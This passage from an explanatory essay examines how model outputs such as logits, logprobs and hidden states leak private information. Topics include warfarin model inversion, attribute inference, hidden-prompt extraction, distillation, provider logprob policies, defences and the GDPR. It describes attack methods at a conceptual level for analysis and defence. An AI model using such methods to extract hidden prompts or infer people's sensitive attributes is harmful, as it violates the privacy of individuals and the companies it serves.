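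| Hidden prompts | Any customer | Often the subject, sometimes the exact wording | The company that wrote the prompt, or anyone it describes | Yes, even from text |
| Model construction | A customer who gets logprobs or can bias the logits | Hidden width, numerical precision, perhaps the output head | The developer | Less than in 2024 |
| Copying by distillation | Any customer | A model that behaves similarly | The developer | Yes, even from text |

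Most of these leaks harm companies more than private individuals. The first two rows are the main exceptions, and for them the second question is the hardest to answer.

### The warfarin case

The drug warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, so researchers have published formulas that predict it from a patient's genes, age, height and other details. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) tested whether someone could run such a formula backwards to learn a patient's genes.

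The attacker knows the dosing formula, the dose the patient finally received, and background information such as age and race. The attacker tries each possible genotype in the formula and favours those that predict a dose close to the real one, taking into account how common each genotype is.

Suppose the formula predicts 5 mg a day for a patient with one VKORC1 genotype, 4 mg with another and 3 mg with the third. Suppose also that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mg, and that the three genotypes are equally common. If the patient takes 3 mg a day, the probabilities of the three genotypes are about 8%, 35% and 57%.

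The researchers fitted a real formula to data from 2,644 patients. Running it backwards predicted a patient's VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. That was only about five percentage points worse than a model trained specifically to predict the genotype. The formula didn't help with CYP2C9, where guessing the most common genotype was already right 75% of the time.

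The attack was only about three points more accurate for the patients in the study than for 853 patients whose data the researchers had kept out of the formula. So roughly 19 of the 22 points came from a general fact about how genes affect the dose, rather than from the formula leaking the study patients' genes. That fact would let an attacker make the same inference about someone who had never taken part.

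Ordinary science has the same effect. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an employer who knows that an applicant smokes can infer that the applicant has a higher risk of cancer, whether or not the applicant was in the study.

Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, note that researchers often count such inferences as science rather than as a privacy risk. They also cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argues instead that an inference from a model is a privacy risk if it reveals more about an individual, even one who wasn't in the training data. Cormode seems right about the harm, since a patient whose insurer guesses their genotype won't care whose records made the guess possible. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because leaving one patient's record out of the study would remove the three points but not the other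 19.

The 36% baseline also makes the formula look more revealing than it is. The frequencies of VKORC1 genotypes differ greatly between populations, so someone who knew a patient's ancestry could probably do better than 36% without the formula.

### What the attacker could infer anyway

A fairer comparison is with imputation, which fills in a missing value using only the known values and data about similar people. Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with several published attacks that use a model's outputs, on census data and Texas hospital records. The attacks were often less accurate than always guessing the most common value. On the census data, two of them identified race correctly only 6% of the time, while always guessing the most common race would have been right 78% of the time. An improved attack that combined the model's confidence with imputation was more accurate than imputation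 alone, but only by one to five percentage points.

These attackers already had plenty of data from the same population. Jayaraman and Evans also tested attackers with less data, asking them to pick the 100 patients they were most confident were Hispanic. The table shows how many of those 100 were Hispanic.

| Records the attacker already has | No access to the model | Model's outputs | Model's weights |
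|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

At most 28% of the patients in this dataset were Hispanic, so an attacker with 50 records and no model did no better than picking at random. Access to the model's weights doubled that attacker's success but barely helped an attacker with 5,000 records. The attacker uses the weights to find the neurons whose activity is most closely related to the sensitive value.

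The answer to the second question therefore depends on what the attacker already knows. A hospital chain may learn nothing new from another hospital's model, while a stranger with a few dozen records could learn a lot. A study can also make a leak look harmless by assuming a well-informed attacker, or alarming by assuming one who knows little.

### The case that the threat is serious

The strongest reason for concern is that outputs are often kept longer or shared more widely than inputs. Suppose a clinic deletes its patients' photographs after a month but keeps the thousand category scores that a classifier gave each one, to monitor the classifier. Someone who later obtains the scores could learn some of what the deleted photographs showed. Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed blurry images from a classifier's thousand category scores.

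Distillation creates similar collections, because developers may save a teacher's soft labels so they don't have to run the teacher again. A company that would not share customers' messages might see no harm in sharing a file of probabilities computed from them.

Open-weight models are easier to attack because anyone can read all of their logits and intermediate states, and the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. This exposure matters most when a model was trained on private records. An attacker can also run the model on inputs they understand, train a probe on the outputs, and then apply the probe to outputs from someone else's copy of the model.

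A dishonest supplier is even more dangerous. The company that supplied the smile detector could learn people's sex from it, even though the detector had only two outputs.

### The case that the threat is small

Most chatbot users see only text, and they typed most of the input themselves. They can't learn anything private from the logits about a photograph they uploaded, and they could learn about the person in it by looking at the photograph or running another classifier on it.

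Attackers also need labelled examples to train a probe. This makes it hard to infer something like a rare diagnosis, but it is a weak obstacle for attributes that are easy to label. In the vision-language experiments, some probes beat chance after only about 100 queries.

The clinic's stored scores can be a threat even though a network's internal states usually leak more than its outputs, because whoever finds the scores may have nothing else. An intruder who has reached the internal states usually has little use for logits, but a company is more likely to protect those states than a column of numbers that it thinks of as the answer.

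Logits alone currently seem to pose little danger to an ordinary chatbot user's privacy. The danger is much greater when a system stores or shares detailed scores about people, or when whoever built the classifier wants to learn the secret. Attacks on hidden prompts are practical enough that a company shouldn't put anything in a prompt that would do serious damage if a customer read it.

### Which providers return logprobs

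OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*, current in late November 2026, tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The guide doesn't explain the restriction. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model writes hidden text before it answers, and the answer's probabilities could reveal something about that text, just as they can reveal a hidden prompt.

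Where logprobs are available, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation allows up to 20 for each token of the reply, but actual support can be more limited. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported getting five logprobs per token from GPT-5.1 but a server error when requesting more than one from GPT-5.2.

Google's position is less clear. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and documentation from LangChain, which makes software for connecting to models, gives the range as 1 to 20 candidates per token. For newer models, the evidence comes from users. One reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly started failing with an error that the model did not support logprobs. Another, in *Missing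 logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. According to a third report, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, Google's newer programming interface has no logprobs option.

Anthropic offers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's service. The interface ignores requests for logprobs and logit bias, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

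| Provider | Logprobs available | Logprobs not available | Maximum per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning effort set to "none" | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, according to users | 20 |
| Anthropic | None through the OpenAI-compatible interface | All Claude models through that interface | None |

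The strongest models from these companies mostly don't return logprobs, and the models that do return them provide far too few to recover a hidden state from a single response. But where a model supports logit bias, a caller may still be able to compare logits without seeing any logprobs. OpenAI still documents a logit-bias option, with values from −100 to 100, though it warns that support for its options varies by model.

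### Defences and what they cost

Returning fewer values is the simplest defence. It doesn't affect people who only read the text, but developers who use probabilities to judge a model's confidence lose some or all of them. Cutting the vision-language models' output to the top 20 logits made the probes much less accurate, though still better than chance.

Rounding can help, depending on which numbers the service rounds. In the earlier example of two hidden questions about Paris, "Marseille" had a probability of 0.3% after one question and 0.001% after the other. Rounding to the nearest percent turns both into zero, which removes the clue. Rounding the corresponding logprobs, about −5.8 and −11.5, to the nearest whole number would still leave them clearly different. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, found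 that rounding a classifier's confidence values could block the kind of attack they studied with very little loss of usefulness.

A caller can reduce random noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. A hundred repetitions reduce independent noise to a tenth of its original size. A service can prevent this by adding the same noise each time a query is repeated, but a caller might then get around it with slightly different queries.

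*Robust Privacy* uses noise in a more sophisticated way. The service adds noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Small changes to the input then rarely change the label, so an attacker learns less from finding the point where the label changes. In one test, the attacker tried to reconstruct faces by repeatedly adjusting an image and watching the label a face classifier returned. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 4%.

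A weaker version of the defence allowed 21% of attacks to succeed and kept the classifier's accuracy at 98.4%. Differentially private training, which adds noise while the model learns, gave similar protection but lowered accuracy to 61.7%. The comparison rather favours the new method, because it was designed for this kind of attack, whereas private training mainly protects individual training records. The smoothed classifier also needs more computation for every query and doesn't prevent distillation.

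Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect what a system releases. A number called ε sets the limit. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1 and about 148 when ε is 5. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

Fredrikson and colleagues tested how this protection would affect warfarin patients. With ε at 1, running the formula backwards predicted VKORC1 only about five points better than guessing, and it worked no better on patients in the training data than on others. In simulations of 90 days of treatment, setting ε to 5 or below raised the risk of death or another bad outcome to as much as 1.26 times the risk under ordinary care, in which every patient starts on the same dose. With ε at 20, the formula revealed nearly as much as one without protection.

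Differential privacy promises to protect only the people in the training data, but it also blocked most of the inference about everyone else, probably because the noise damaged the formula's account of how genes affect the dose. That relationship makes the formula medically useful, and no defence could hide it from an attacker while leaving it in a formula that anyone can read. Better privacy methods may lose less accuracy, but they can't remove this conflict. Fredrikson and colleagues suggest restricting access to the model in such cases.

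Jayaraman and Evans likewise found that neither differentially private training nor removing the most vulnerable records from the training data stopped their attack on the weights. The attack uses what a model has learned about the whole population, which doesn't depend much on any one record.

Developers can also delete heads that they no longer need before releasing a model. The digit classifier gives exactly the same ten scores without its three auxiliary logits, but a language model that predicts several tokens ahead would be slower without its extra heads. Deletion leaves the backbone unchanged, so someone who has the weights can train a new head. It therefore mainly protects against people who see only the outputs.

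### The cost to auditors

When a provider withholds logprobs to stop attackers, outside auditors lose access too. Customers lose the cheapest way to notice that the provider has changed a model, and researchers lose signatures they could use to determine which model produced a text.

However, the two groups need somewhat different outputs. The test for silent changes needs only a few logprobs for one token, while exact recovery of hidden prompts works best with thousands of logprobs at each of many steps. A service that returned only the top 20 logprobs, and didn't let callers use logit bias to bring other tokens into the list, would still allow the test for silent changes but block the most effective attacks. It would still reveal some information, such as the precision of the logits, but that seems acceptable in exchange for letting customers check what they are paying for.

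Other audits need nearly all of a model's outputs. For example, comparing a fine-tuned model with its base can depend on small changes in the probabilities of tokens that neither model is likely to choose. For these audits, a provider could give complete outputs to a few approved auditors under a confidentiality agreement. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. But such arrangements help only the auditors whom a regulator or company selects, and independent researchers have found many of the problems with deployed models.

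### When outputs and models count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. It clearly applies to a smile score stored next to a customer's name, but it is harder to say whether it applies to the model that produced the score.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a large language model doesn't store personal data, though its outputs can contain some. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, was more cautious in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. According to the opinion, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and regulators have to judge each case. For a model to count as anonymous, it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in its training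 set, or obtain such data by querying it, by any means someone is reasonably likely to use.

The opinion lists membership inference, attribute inference and model inversion among the attacks that a developer's tests may need to cover. Research on leakage therefore has legal consequences, because a cheaper attack could change the status of a model that its developer had good reason to consider anonymous. The phrase "reasonably likely" serves a similar purpose to the fourth question in the threat test. An attack that takes thousands of shadow models to learn one fact about one photograph might not count as reasonably likely, while one that costs a few dollars probably would.

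Whether logits are personal data also depends on who holds them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data stripped of names is not necessarily personal data for every holder, because some may have no realistic way to identify anyone. A file of logits without names could therefore be personal data for the clinic that made it but not for a contractor who analyses it. The contractor has a weaker case if the logits themselves help to identify people. Song and Shmatikov used the hidden state of a gender classifier to pick the right person out of 500 about a third of the time, though the classifier's two scores would reveal far less.

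The GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, among other things. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection extends to data from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation, such as the name of a spouse. It isn't clear how far this reasoning goes. A spouse's name is fairly conclusive evidence, unlike the output of a probe that guesses race correctly 62% of the time, and almost any data about people would need extra protection if a weak correlation were enough.

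### Security categories and trade secrets

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. Its 2025 edition lists four kinds of privacy attack on models that classify or predict: reconstructing training data, inferring whether a record was in the data, inferring general properties of the data, and extracting the model. For models that generate text, it also covers extracting hidden prompts.

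This list doesn't quite fit the leaks discussed here. It counts copying a model as a privacy attack, although the victim is usually a company. And none of its four headings for predictive models covers the clinic's problem, in which scores reveal something about an input that the model has just processed but never trained on. A security team using the list might therefore overlook the leak that matters most to the people in the photographs.

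Companies may regard a model's width or system prompt as a trade secret, but trade-secret law gives limited protection against someone who works it out. US federal law doesn't treat reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret. EU law allows people to study and test a publicly available product unless they are under a valid legal duty not to. Model providers often forbid reverse engineering in their terms of service, so a customer who estimates a model's width may be breaking a contract even if the method is otherwise lawful. A company also has to take reasonable steps to protect a trade secret, which could be hard to show for a number that anyone can calculate from outputs the company sells.

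### Whether purpose limits can cover what a model learns unasked

The GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Overlearning suggests an argument that this can't work for neural networks:

1. An organisation may train a network only for a purpose it has specified.
2. A network trained for that purpose also learns to distinguish things that have nothing to do with it.
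3. Nobody can list in advance everything that the network will learn.
4. So limiting the purpose of training doesn't limit what the trained network can reveal.

The argument is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than it first appears. The law restricts what organisations do with data, but it doesn't require a network to be incapable of other uses. If a shop trains a classifier to estimate customers' ages and then uses the classifier's hidden states to infer their race, inferring race is a new act that the law can forbid, even though the network made it easy.

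A critic could object that the rule is nearly impossible to enforce. Training a probe may take a few minutes on the company's own computers, and it leaves no trace in the original model or in anything customers see. This is a serious problem, but it isn't unique to neural networks. A company with a file of photographs could also sort them by race without telling anyone.

Other GDPR rules are better suited to the leak itself. Organisations must limit personal data to what their purpose requires and design their systems accordingly. An age-check service that only needs to know whether a customer is over 18 can return "yes" or "no" and delete the scores and hidden states. This doesn't require anyone to know everything the network has learned, so the third step of the argument doesn't matter here.

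This approach works less well for a general-purpose model, because almost any use fits the purpose of answering people's questions. It also doesn't remove information from the weights. But for a classifier with one task, it removes most of what an outsider could exploit, and the company would have to go back to the original data or run the network again to learn anything more.
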